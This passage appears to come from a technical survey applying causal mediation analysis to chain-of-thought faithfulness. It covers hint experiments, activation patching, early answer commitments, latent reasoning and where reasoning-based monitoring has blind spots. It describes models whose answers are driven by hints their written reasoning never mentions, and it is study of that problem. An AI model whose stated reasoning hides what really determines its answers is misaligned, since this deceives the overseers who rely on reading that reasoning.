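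An experimenter could instead try to split the hint by content, for instance into the professor's authority and the suggested letter. This looks more like separating nicotine from tar and has the same weakness. Each part could affect both the reasoning and the answer, so the two conditions would need evidence, a problem that splitting the prompt by time avoids.

### Drawing the reasoning at random

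Interventional effects keep the treatment whole and change how the mediator gets its value. Each unit receives a random draw from the distribution of the mediator under one setting of the cause, instead of the value that this particular unit would have had. With G(x) for a reasoning text drawn at random from the distribution of R(x), the effects that correspond to the NDE and NIE are:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(x, G(x*))] − E[Y(x*, G(x*))]

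Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(x*, G(x))] − E[Y(x*, G(x*))]

The draw is independent of everything else about the unit, so no cross-world assumption is needed, but the distribution it comes from matters. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) defines the draw within groups of units that share background characteristics. For a language model, the most important characteristic is the question.

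Suppose the experimenter makes the draws separately for each question. The average of Y(x, G(x*)) for one question is then:

Σ E[Y(x, r)] × P(R(x*) = r)

Cross-world independence gives the same sum for Y(x, R(x*)), so the interventional and natural effects are equal if the program draws the noise for the reasoning independently of the noise for the answer. With the invented numbers for the mound-builder question, the interventional and natural direct effects are both 0.24, and the indirect effects are both 0.375. The earlier method of transplanting many freshly sampled chains of thought estimates both kinds of effect.

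### An indirect effect when no question has one

The equality can fail if the draws are not conditioned on which question is being asked. Miles proposes the sharp null criterion, under which any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual unit has one. Natural indirect effects satisfy this criterion, but interventional indirect effects may not.

Suppose half of a test's questions are trivia and half are arithmetic. The model recalls the answers to the trivia questions and ignores its chain-of-thought, but on arithmetic it copies the result from its chain-of-thought.

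| | Trivia | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without the hint | against B | against B |
| Reasoning with the hint | for B | against B |
| Answer | A, whatever the reasoning | the option the reasoning favours |

The hint has no indirect effect on the answer to any question. It changes the reasoning on trivia questions, but the answers there don't depend on the reasoning. Arithmetic answers do depend on the reasoning, which the hint doesn't change.

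Now suppose the experimenter pools the questions. Across the whole test, the reasoning favours B in 0% of cases without the hint and in 50% with it. For each question, the experimenter draws a conclusion at these pooled rates and supplies reasoning about that question which reaches it. The trivia answers stay the same. The chance of B on arithmetic rises from 0 to 0.50, because half of those questions now receive reasoning for B that the model would never have written for them. The interventional indirect effect is:

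0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25

The earlier example of pooled records also produced a false indirect effect, but there the question's difficulty had distorted the data. Here every transplant is accurate, and the false effect comes from how the quantity is defined. If a share p of the questions are trivia, the effect is p(1 − p), which is largest when half the questions are trivia. Miles gives a counterexample with a yes-or-no outcome in which the effect can be arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

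A critic who rejects cross-world counterfactuals might also reject a criterion based on them, so Miles offers a version without them. Under this version, a unit counts as unmediated if the cause doesn't change its mediator or if no change in its mediator would alter its outcome. The trivia and arithmetic questions meet this stricter condition too, so the objection doesn't depend on accepting natural effects.

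Pooling can even give the wrong sign. Suppose a test has three groups of questions:

| Share of questions | Reasoning without the hint | Reasoning with the hint | Does the answer follow the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | against B | for B | yes |
| 40% | for B | against B | no |
| 40% | for B | for B | yes |

The hint moves the answer to B through the reasoning in 20% of the questions and never moves it away, so the natural indirect effect is 0.20. But the pooled share of reasoning for B falls from 80% to 60%. The answer follows the reasoning in 60% of the questions, so the pooled indirect effect is 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.12. The pooled effect is negative even though the indirect effect is not negative for any question, which violates what Miles calls the monotonicity criterion.

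Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who expected the first kind of failure only in extremely unusual settings, because it requires the cause to affect the mediator in one group of units and the mediator to affect the outcome in an entirely different group. Miles replies that researchers must add an assumption to rule this out, and he proves that the sign can still be wrong when the two groups overlap. The conditions for failure might not be so unusual in a language model benchmark that mixes subjects. A model could plausibly need its written working for some subjects, but for others recall the answer and write working that doesn't affect it.

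Didelez and colleagues accept a random draw as the basis of a natural effect only if drawing the mediator from its distribution under x, with the cause also set to x, reproduces the ordinary results under x. The trivia and arithmetic example fails this requirement because ordinary hinted runs never end in B, while hinted prompts with pooled draws end in B 25% of the time. An experimenter could tell from this discrepancy that the draws are too coarse.

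Separate draws for each question remove the problem only if the noise is independent. If the program reuses random numbers, the table could describe a single question on which the model behaves as it does on trivia for half of the random numbers and as it does on arithmetic for the other half. Fresh draws of the reasoning would then give an indirect effect of 0.25, even though no single run has an indirect effect.

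Pooled effects still have a meaning, as Miles shows with data on HIV patients in Nigeria. The mediator was adherence to treatment, and the outcome was whether the treatment failed to control the virus. The estimated effect was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. A true value of 0.0014 would mean that, among patients on one drug combination, failure is 0.14 percentage points more common when their adherence is drawn at random from levels typical of that combination than when it is drawn from levels typical of the other. It would not show that the drugs affected any patient's outcome through adherence.

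### Cross-world quantities as mixtures

Nabi and Benkeser keep the natural effects but look for conditions under which a single world is enough to express them. Their mediator M has two values, and they introduce a marker S, a trait that each unit has before treatment and that treatment can't change. With 0 for the control condition and 1 for treatment, two assumptions tie the marker to the mediator:

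- Necessity: when S = 0, the mediator is absent with or without treatment.
- Sufficiency under control: when S = 1, the mediator is present without treatment.

Together they imply that S = M(0). The cross-world average then becomes a weighted sum over two groups:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] × P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] × P(S = 0)

Each term on the right sets the treatment and the mediator once, for people with a known trait. The natural direct effect likewise becomes an average of controlled direct effects, one for each group. In one example, the treatment is chlorinating a water supply, the mediator is faecal contamination at a household's tap, and the marker is a source of contamination upstream. Necessity means that taps with no source upstream stay clean, and sufficiency means that a source always contaminates the tap if nobody adds chlorine.

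The two assumptions also imply that treatment can prevent the mediator but never cause it. For treatments that cause the mediator, Nabi and Benkeser replace the second assumption with sufficiency under treatment. S then equals M(1), which gives the total direct and pure indirect effects.

Calculating these mixtures from data takes assumptions beyond the usual ones about consistency, positivity and confounding. Treatment must be independent of the marker within groups that share background characteristics. There must be no confounding of treatment, mediator and outcome within each marker group. Once the treatment, mediator and background are known, the marker must provide no further information about the outcome. This last assumption serves much of the same purpose as cross-world independence, since the marker equals the mediator's value in the other world, but researchers could test it if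 they found a way to measure the marker.

The professor's hint makes reasoning for B more common, so we use sufficiency under treatment. The marker is then whether a run's reasoning would favour B with the hint. In the invented numbers, it would in 60% of runs. Weighting the controlled direct effects by 60% and 40% gives 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.19, the total direct effect found earlier.

Necessity now requires the assumption that the hint never turns a run's reasoning away from B. This assumption is doubtful for real models, given the negative indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured for one kind of hint. With sampling, whether it holds also depends on how the program pairs random numbers across prompts, because changing the order of the vocabulary can change which conclusions are reversed. An experimenter who can rerun the model has little need for the assumption, because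 running the hinted prompt shows directly which answer the reasoning favours.

### Choosing a definition

Natural effects are still the right choice for a claim about one run, such as whether a transcript would have ended in A without the professor, because the other definitions mostly concern averages. However, claims about reasoning the model never wrote depend on the sampler's coupling.

The split prompt is more natural for a developer who controls what the model receives at each stage. If a company plans to delete unsolicited opinions from the prompt before the model answers, the relevant quantity is the answer rate with x_R hinted and x_Y plain, and the experiment reproduces the planned system exactly. The split also doesn't require anyone to read or classify the reasoning, so a provider that keeps its models' chains of thought secret could change the prompt between the two stages and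 publish only the four answer rates.

Interventional effects with separate draws for each question suit changes to training, such as the earlier case of a developer who trains a model so that hints no longer alter its reasoning. Such training changes how often each text appears but does not preserve what any particular run would have written. Pooled draws have a clearer use in health disparities research, where a policy might give one group the same distribution of some resource as another. For a language model, pooled draws would assign conclusions without regard to the question, which has no obvious use.

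The mixtures are most useful when nobody can repeat the run, as with patients or logs from a withdrawn model. They require a stable trait that determines what the mediator would have been, and a researcher with only logs would have to argue that the trait exists without observing it.

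## Hidden state shared by the reasoning and the answer

To define how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, it is enough to treat the model's internal activations as part of the functions f and g. But the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so an internal change caused by the hint can affect both. Transplanting only the text can't show which internal route the effect took, and transplanting activations along with the text can change the size of the indirect effect.

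### What the answer can read

Attention gives the answer access to hidden states at both the question's and the reasoning's positions. The tokens themselves enter only at the bottom of the network, where each becomes a vector that encodes the token and its position. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, write the rest of the computation as:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

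The state of token i after layer l is h(i, l). The term a(i, l) is what attention gathers from the previous layer's states for all tokens up to i, and m(i, l) comes from a small network that processes each position separately. In a hinted run, the state at the word "maize" may therefore encode the professor's choice, even though the word is the same as in a plain run.

The prompt and the text so far determine every hidden state, so sharing these states between the reasoning and the answer adds no random confounding. The natural effects through the text remain identified if the model samples the reasoning and the answer with independent noise.

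The shared states make the effects harder to interpret. A direct effect of 0.24 could arise because the model attends to the professor's sentence when it answers, or because its hidden state already determined B before it generated any reasoning and the reasoning didn't change that.

### An answer settled before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early commitments in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each kind, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these states over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for those it answered "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each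 new question by how closely its state aligned with that direction.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. It was lowest, at 0.69 to 0.88, for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

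A state can predict the answer without affecting it, so Cox and colleagues also steered the model by adding multiples of the direction to its hidden states as it wrote. This changed answers more often than adding orthogonal vectors of the same length. In some cases the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when the model wrote, for a sports question, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises stayed true but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

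The invented fact about Messi suggests that steering affected the answer through the text, since a reader who believed it would reach the same answer, while the conclusions that didn't follow from the reasoning suggest an effect that bypasses the text. Cox and colleagues can't separate the two routes, however, because they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, which may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no". They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

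A model that commits to an answer early can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. But when they supplied misleading reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers. Finding an early commitment therefore doesn't show how large a hint's direct effect will be.

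Other methods detect a commitment without training a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to activations. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) calculates the model's preference among the possible answers at each step and records when that preference stabilises. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses a model trained to interpret activations, asks it questions in ordinary language, and finds that the results depend on how the question is worded.

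### The recanting witness

With C for the internal commitment, the hint can affect the answer along four paths:

- x → Y: the model consults the hint when it answers.
- x → C → Y: the hint changes the commitment, which affects the answer directly.
- x → R → Y: the hint changes the reasoning without changing the commitment.
- x → C → R → Y: the hint changes the commitment, which changes the reasoning.

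Isolating the last path requires C to have its hinted value when it affects the reasoning and its plain value when it affects the answer. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable that must take different values on different paths a recanting witness. Steen and Vansteelandt express the same condition in terms of arrows, stating that an effect is identifiable only if each arrow leaving the cause carries a single value of the cause. Here the arrow from x to C would have to carry two.

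*Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) gives a medical example in which the witness is toxicity. An HIV drug's toxicity can make patients skip doses and can also harm them directly. The drug's overall effect through adherence is then unidentifiable, even if researchers measure toxicity. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) gives the general result. The separate effects along the two paths through the witness, which for the hint are x → C → Y and x → C → R → Y, can't be identified. The other two effects can be identified under standard assumptions if the witness is measured.

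The missing information is how the witness's two values go together. A version of the counterexample by Avin and colleagues shows why this matters. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and that two models commit to these options:

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint, both models | B | A | A |
| With the hint, first model | A | B | B |
| With the hint, second model | B | B | A |

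Both models commit to B on a third of the questions without the hint and on two thirds with it. Suppose the reasoning always argues for the option the model has committed to, and the model answers B only if both the reasoning and its current commitment favour B. The two models then give identical pooled results, even if an experimenter dictates the reasoning. But if the reasoning produced without the hint is placed after the same question's hinted prompt, the first model never answers B, while the second does so on a third of the questions. Subtracting the baseline of one third gives an NDE of −1/3 for the first model and 0 for the second.

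Avin and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the same unit under both values of the cause, but a model can be run on the same question under both prompts, which reveals both values of C. For a single question in a standard transformer, C has only one value under each prompt, so the pairing is known. The recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent us from measuring the NDE and NIE by transplanting text, but text alone can't divide those effects among the four paths.

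### Setting the activations directly

An experimenter who has located the commitment can overwrite it, giving one value to the reasoning stage and another to the answer stage. The earlier invented numbers can be extended to show what this would add. Suppose the reasoning favours B in 20% of runs when the prompt has the hint but the commitment is the plain one. Suppose also that, with the plain prompt but the hinted commitment at the answer stage, the chance of B is 0.20 after reasoning against B and 0.90 after reasoning for it. Switching one path at a time gives:

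| Path switched to the hint | Chance of B afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.125 | |
| x → R → Y | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| x → C → R → Y | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| x → C → Y | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| x → Y | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Transplanting text yields only the values 0.125, 0.50 and 0.69, which show that 0.375 of the effect passes through the reasoning and 0.19 does not. The activations also show that most of the indirect effect, 0.30 of 0.375, begins with an early commitment. Switching in a different order could give different shares because the paths interact.

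In medicine, the middle value of 0.50 cannot be identified, but researchers could estimate 0.20 and 0.62 from data if the witness varied among patients given the same treatment. In a language model, an ordinary transplant gives 0.50, while 0.20 and 0.62 are harder to obtain because they require a commitment that the prompt in question never produces. The experimenter has to insert it, and also has to find every place where the network encodes the commitment, since any copy left in place would continue to affect the result.

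### Moving the text or moving the stored states

When an experimenter transplants the reasoning text into a new prompt, the model recomputes the hidden states at the reasoning's positions based on that prompt. The experimenter could instead copy the stored states from the original run. The mediator would then be the text plus everything the network had computed at its positions, rather than the text alone.

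Suppose the model writes "I'll compare the options and choose the best match" both with and without the hint. The words are identical, but in the hinted run the states at those words also encode the professor's choice. The chance of B depends on which states the answer can draw on:

| States at the question's positions | States at the reasoning's positions | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 0.10 |
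| plain | hinted | 0.50 |
| hinted | plain | 0.30 |
| hinted | hinted | 0.60 |

The total effect is 0.50. If the text is the mediator, placing the hinted run's reasoning after the plain prompt leaves the chance of B at 0.10, because the words are the same in both runs and the model recomputes the states without the hint. The NIE is therefore 0 and the NDE is 0.50. If the stored states are the mediator, moving them to the plain run raises the chance of B from 0.10 to 0.50. The NIE is then 0.40, the NDE is 0.20, and the interaction is −0.10.

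Information about the hint that exists only in the stored states counts as direct under the first definition and as indirect under the second. The text is the right mediator for someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because the other 0.40 does not show in the text. The stored states matter to a developer who wants to remove the hint before the model answers. If the software deleted the professor's sentence but kept the stored states for the reasoning, the model would still answer B half the time. Recomputing those states would reduce this to 10%.

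The hint makes the prompt longer, so the same reasoning word has a different position in each run, and its hidden state encodes that position. Padding the plain prompt with neutral text as long as the hint avoids this mismatch when copying states between runs. The experimenter must also stop copying states before the position that predicts the answer. The state there already contains the model's choice, so copying it would make almost any effect look indirect.

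### The extra computation that any text provides

Written reasoning can help a model even if the words have no useful meaning, because each token gives the network another position at which to compute. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of intermediate tokens on some tasks.

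Written reasoning lets a model perform more successive steps of computation than filler does. In the equation from Yeo and colleagues, attention at each layer draws on the layer below, so a network with 30 layers can apply at most 30 layers in succession before it picks a token. That token then becomes input to the first layer, and the model can build on it. A fixed row of dots adds positions that the model can process in parallel, but gives it no way to feed a result back to the first layer. Any calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the tokens the model writes, though not necessarily in a form that a reader would understand.

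Extra computation affects the NIE only if the hint changes how much the model writes. Suppose the model writes 300 tokens without the hint and 20 with it, and answers B with probability 0.50 when the short text follows the plain prompt. If padding that text to 300 tokens with filler lowered the probability to 0.40, about 0.10 of the NIE would come from having fewer tokens to compute over rather than from the text's content. This estimate is imperfect because the padding might itself confuse the model.

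### When arithmetic answers become determined

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that need written working, unlike the anachronism and social questions that Cox and colleagues used, which need little or none. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model sees three worked examples, then restates the equations, calculates B, substitutes it and calculates A. Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe at every token position and layer to read a variable's value from the hidden state, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing.

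Before the reasoning began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B found the final answer in 17.9% of these problems, compared with 10% for a uniform guess among ten digits. During the reasoning, the best accuracy was at least 97%. Across nine models, the best accuracy before the reasoning ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. Probes found the intermediate value B more often at that stage, with accuracy between 29% and 67%, so the models had sometimes done part of the work by then. A linear probe could also miss a value that the network encodes nonlinearly.

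Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing hidden states in one run with states saved from a different problem while keeping the run's text fixed. Each patch covered one equation and four layers. They counted a patch as successful if the model gave the other problem's answer. Patches in the reasoning often succeeded, especially in its most recent relevant steps, while patches in the question had little effect on the final answer.

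This is good evidence that the models calculated these answers as they wrote, but weaker evidence that they could not have used the question directly. The reasoning restated every equation, so the model did not need to refer back to the question, and a patch to four layers leaves copies of the information in the other layers. Kudo and colleagues also do not study the question's effect on the reasoning, so their success rates are not natural indirect effects.

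They see no real conflict with the finding that answers can be decoded before the reasoning, since a model can answer many of those questions from factual or commonsense knowledge. The early probes did worse on logical deduction, where the model has to work through steps. The size of the effect through an early commitment probably depends on whether the model can answer the question without writing out its reasoning.

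### The CoT Mediation Index

The three researchers behind *Bypassing the Rationale* propose a score for how much an answer depends on hidden states in the reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, define it by patching a run that includes reasoning with states from a matched run that doesn't:

CMI = max(0, D − K) / max(D + K, ε)

D is the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer from patching the reasoning's positions. K is the drop from patching the same number of random positions elsewhere in the prompt. Any rise in log-probability counts as a drop of zero. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bypass score is 1 − CMI.

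Sathyanarayanan and colleagues ran a pilot with eight prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The score was 0 for both factual questions, between 0 and 0.125 for the three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.367 and 0.564 for the three logic problems. The results table has a mean of 0.142 and a maximum of 0.564, but the text gives 0.166 and 0.375. They conclude that chains of thought are frequently "decorative".

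The index alone can't support that conclusion. If patching the reasoning and patching the rest of the prompt each lower the answer's log-probability by 5, the CMI is 0 and the bypass score is 1, even though the answer depends heavily on both. For a score of 0.5, patching the reasoning must lower the log-probability three times as much as patching the control positions. Those positions can include the question, which any sensible answer should depend on.

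Averaging over layers also lowers the score. One arithmetic problem had a mean CMI of 0.080 but reached 1.0 in some span of layers. Once attention has copied information from the reasoning to later positions, patching the reasoning's positions at higher layers can't remove those copies. In DialoGPT-large, an older model tested on different questions, the score peaked in roughly the first three layers.

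Another problem is that the pilot model would almost never have written the reference answers. It assigned them log-probabilities between about −12 and −25, so even the most likely had a probability below 1 in 100,000. The scores therefore describe changes in the probability of very unlikely strings.

### The case that reasoning is latent

Wang argues that researchers should treat reasoning as something that happens mainly in hidden states, with the written text as a partial report. He compares this view with two rivals, that the content of the text does the work and that any additional computation would do. His proposed design has six conditions:

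- a baseline;
- a change to the content of the reasoning, and a control with similar length but no relevant content;
- a targeted change to the hidden states, and a sham change of matched cost;
- additional computation with no targeted change to either.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each view, Wang selected the method that did best on validation questions, then compared the selected methods using equal amounts of computation, counting generated tokens, interventions, calls to checking programs and other operations. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school mathematics problems, methods that alter hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where Wang made success depend on a written search plan, text-based methods did best, by 2.3 points. On harder mathematics, additional computation did best, by 3.4 points. The best method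 type in each setting was the same for all three models.

Wang also looked for hidden states that carry the model's progress towards an answer. On GSM8K-Platinum, an early readout of these states had an AUC of 0.70. Removing the states lowered performance by 8.6 points more than a sham removal did, and inserting correct states into failed runs raised it by 6.3 points more than a random patch did. Keeping the states while corrupting the text left performance 4.9 points higher than keeping the text while removing the states. On HotpotQA, keeping the text instead left performance 1.9 points higher.

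The matched controls make it unlikely that general disruption explains these results, though the summary tables give no margins of error for gaps of 2 or 3 points. The larger difficulty is that words in the reasoning can affect the answer only through the hidden states that the transformer computes from them. Removing those states can prevent the model from using the text, and the damage would look like evidence against the text's role. Improving accuracy by altering hidden states also doesn't show how a hint affects an ordinary run. Wang himself presents the latent view as a default that may not hold for every task.

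### Activations that no text would produce

Activation patching can resemble a natural indirect effect quite closely. Yeo and colleagues describe a common version with three runs: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run in which the experimenter restores a single state from the clean run. The indirect effect through that state is the increase in the original answer's probability from the second run to the third, with the corrupted prompt as the reference.

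The result of restoring a hidden state depends on how the input was corrupted. Yeo and colleagues asked Gemma2-2B-chat to pick the illogical statement from a pair. Adding random noise to the input vectors made the model give both answers similar probabilities, as if it no longer understood the task. Replacing words to make a sensible alternative question swapped the probabilities cleanly. Restoring a state after adding noise may therefore measure recovery from confusion rather than the effect of the information the experimenter meant to study. The plain and hinted prompts avoid this problem because both are ordinary text.

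Even patching a hidden state from one ordinary run into another creates a combination of states that no text would produce. Kudo and colleagues caution that a hidden state carries mixed information, so replacing it to change one number may change other things too. Steering can take the network further from its usual states. As Cox and colleagues increased the steering strength, more outputs contained no readable answer, and even random directions changed about half of the answers, as guessing would on yes-or-no questions.

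### Models that reason in vectors

Some models replace part of the written reasoning with continuous vectors. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. The mediator is then a sequence of vectors that nobody can read. Because information can return to the first layer without being written as a token, the argument that long calculations must go through written tokens doesn't apply to these models.

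The definitions of the NDE and NIE still apply, with the vectors as R. If the model computes the vectors without sampling, ordinary runs won't pair one prompt with the vectors from a different prompt, so the experimenter has to insert those vectors, as with greedy decoding. There are still two possible mediators, because the experimenter can copy only the vectors that the model fed back or also the stored states at every layer above them.

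In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied mediation analysis to three such models that answer questions about images. They first changed the whole input and found that the resulting vectors were very similar across questions and tasks, and became more alike as the reasoning continued. In LVR, one of the three models, this happened as early as the second step.

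They then overwrote every vector in another model, Monet, with the same fixed values. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. In a third model, replacing the vectors with random noise also made little difference. Both links that an indirect effect needs were therefore weak. Changes to individual answers could cancel out in an accuracy score, so these figures don't show that every question had an indirect effect of zero.

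When Li and colleagues trained a model on the same source data to describe the imagined images in words, it beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks. This result covers particular visual models, not continuous reasoning in general. Wang cites work by Hao and colleagues in which reasoning in vectors outperformed written reasoning on tasks that benefit from backtracking, so the answer may depend more on the vectors in a model whose training encourages their use.

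## Experiments that measure the effects

Two groups of researchers have estimated both natural effects for written reasoning, one by rewriting questions and the other by adding hints. Others have transplanted part of the reasoning, swapped it between models or edited it, which measures a related but different quantity. The studies also differ in the outcome they record and in which cases they keep, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly.

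### Rewritten questions and lost accuracy

Paul and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2024, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They used 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 175 questions from a test of causal understanding. For StrategyQA and the causal test, GPT-4 rewrote each question so that the correct answer changed, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. For GSM8K, a program replaced the numbers in each problem.

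The outcome is accuracy. With x* for the original question and x for the altered one, the effects are:

NDE = Acc[Y(x*, R(x*))] − Acc[Y(x, R(x*))]

NIE = Acc[Y(x*, R(x*))] − Acc[Y(x*, R(x))]

These are Pearl's two effects with the subtraction reversed, so a positive number is a loss of accuracy. The results are in percentage points:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | NIE | NDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
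| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48 |

The original and altered questions have different correct answers, and Paul and colleagues don't state which one they used to score the model on the altered question. They take a large direct effect to mean that the model attends more to the question than to the reasoning, which only makes sense if they used the original answer. A model that ignored the old reasoning and solved the altered question would lose accuracy when scored against the original answer, but would do well when scored against the new one.

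The GSM8K figures suggest the same conclusion. Subtracting the NIE from ChatGPT's accuracy leaves 13.8%, so ChatGPT rarely reached the original answer when the original problem came with reasoning about other numbers. Subtracting the NDE leaves 69.1% for the altered problem with the original reasoning. If this accuracy was scored against the original answer, ChatGPT followed the supplied reasoning in both conditions. Scoring against the new answer would mean that ChatGPT followed mismatched reasoning in the first condition but ignored it in the second.

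The same subtraction for GPT-4 gives 60.1% and 51.1%, so GPT-4 kept the original answer in most cases even when the reasoning concerned other numbers. Paul and colleagues noticed that it often treated the supplied steps as mistaken and wrote correct ones. In those cases, its answer depended on its new reasoning about the original problem. These corrections lower the NIE of 21.01 because it measures only the effect of the supplied steps, even though the corrections are also written reasoning.

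Accuracy also limits how large these effects can be, since a model that solves 30% of problems can't lose more than 30 points. ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 65.6 points on two-step problems to 25 on seven-step problems, and LLaMA-3-70B's fell from 66.9 to 0. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, but longer problems are usually harder, so the models may have had less accuracy to lose.

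### Reasoning written by another model

A natural effect requires reasoning that the tested model wrote itself. Paul and colleagues define their natural effects this way, but according to their implementation notes, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. They also print a prompt for generating counterfactual reasoning about the original question. One of their examples asks whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA, and its counterfactual reasoning includes the false claim that the party was registered there. Using this reasoning would measure the effect of an edit, because a natural effect requires the model's reasoning about an altered question.

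For twelve models, including ChatGPT, the paper also reports "controlled" effects, for which GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for both versions of each question. These differ from natural effects only in that another model wrote the reasoning. They are not controlled effects in Pearl's sense, because the reasoning still changes with the question.

ChatGPT probably wrote its own reasoning for the natural effects. On StrategyQA, its indirect effect was 15.3 points by the natural method and 2.6 points with GPT-4's reasoning. On causal understanding, the figures were 21.1 and 4.6. If GPT-4 had written the same reasoning for both methods, the figures should have agreed.

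The effects can also change a lot depending on which model wrote the reasoning. LLaMA-2-70B's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 12.1 points with its own reasoning and 24.1 with GPT-4's, so the change isn't always in the same direction. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's indirect effect hardly changed, but its direct effect rose from 1.01 to 16.6. The controlled figures therefore measure how models respond to GPT-4's reasoning and are a poor guide to how those models use their own.

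### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Zaman and Srivastava, who presented their work at the ACL conference in 2026, kept the question and added a hint. They tried three kinds:

- a sentence reporting a Stanford professor's opinion;
- XML metadata that contains the suggested answer;
- black squares that mark the correct option in several worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself.

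The experiments tested three small models on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The outcome was the probability of the hinted option. Both effects were calculated with Pearl's formulas, using the plain prompt and its reasoning as the baseline.

With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three tests. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, but the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA.

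The other hints gave a clearer contrast. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model can copy it and write a justification, whereas the squares are subtler and influence the answer through the reasoning.

The hints also differed greatly in strength. On ARC-Easy, metadata made Gemma-3-4B switch to the suggested answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, and black squares did so on 69. Comparing metadata with squares therefore partly compares a strong hint with a weak one. Testing weaker metadata, such as a field that lists the answer as unconfirmed, would help separate the effect of a hint's form from that of its strength.

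Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect with metadata on both of its tests, but it still switched to the suggested answer on 156 of 500 OpenbookQA questions and 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. The metadata could evidently change its answer even though its written reasoning, on average, favoured other options.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured both effects on the combined probability of the options that the hint didn't suggest. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often for this outcome than for the probability of the hinted option. They conclude that reasoning can also work by suppressing the alternatives. However, if the option letters shared all the probability, the two outcomes would give effects of the same size, because any loss for the other options would be a gain for the hinted one. The results can differ only because some probability goes to tokens that aren't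 option letters, so the difference may partly reflect how likely the model is to print an option letter at all.

### Selecting cases by their reasoning or answer

The mediation estimates from Zaman and Srivastava cover only reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. Other studies also require the run to end in the hinted answer. Both filters select runs based on something that happens after the hint is in the prompt, and either can change the estimate considerably.

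The invented numbers for the mound-builder question show how. With the hint, 60 of every 100 runs produce reasoning for B. Suppose that 48 of those 60 texts mention the professor, and that the 40 texts against B never do. Suppose also that the effect of a text depends only on which option it favours. The researcher keeps some of the hinted runs and places their reasoning after the plain prompt:

| Hinted runs kept | Share with reasoning for B | Estimated NIE |
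|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 0.375 |
| Only those that answer B | 83% | 0.545 |
| Only silent reasoning | 23% | 0.098 |
| Only silent reasoning that leads to the answer B | 49% | 0.290 |

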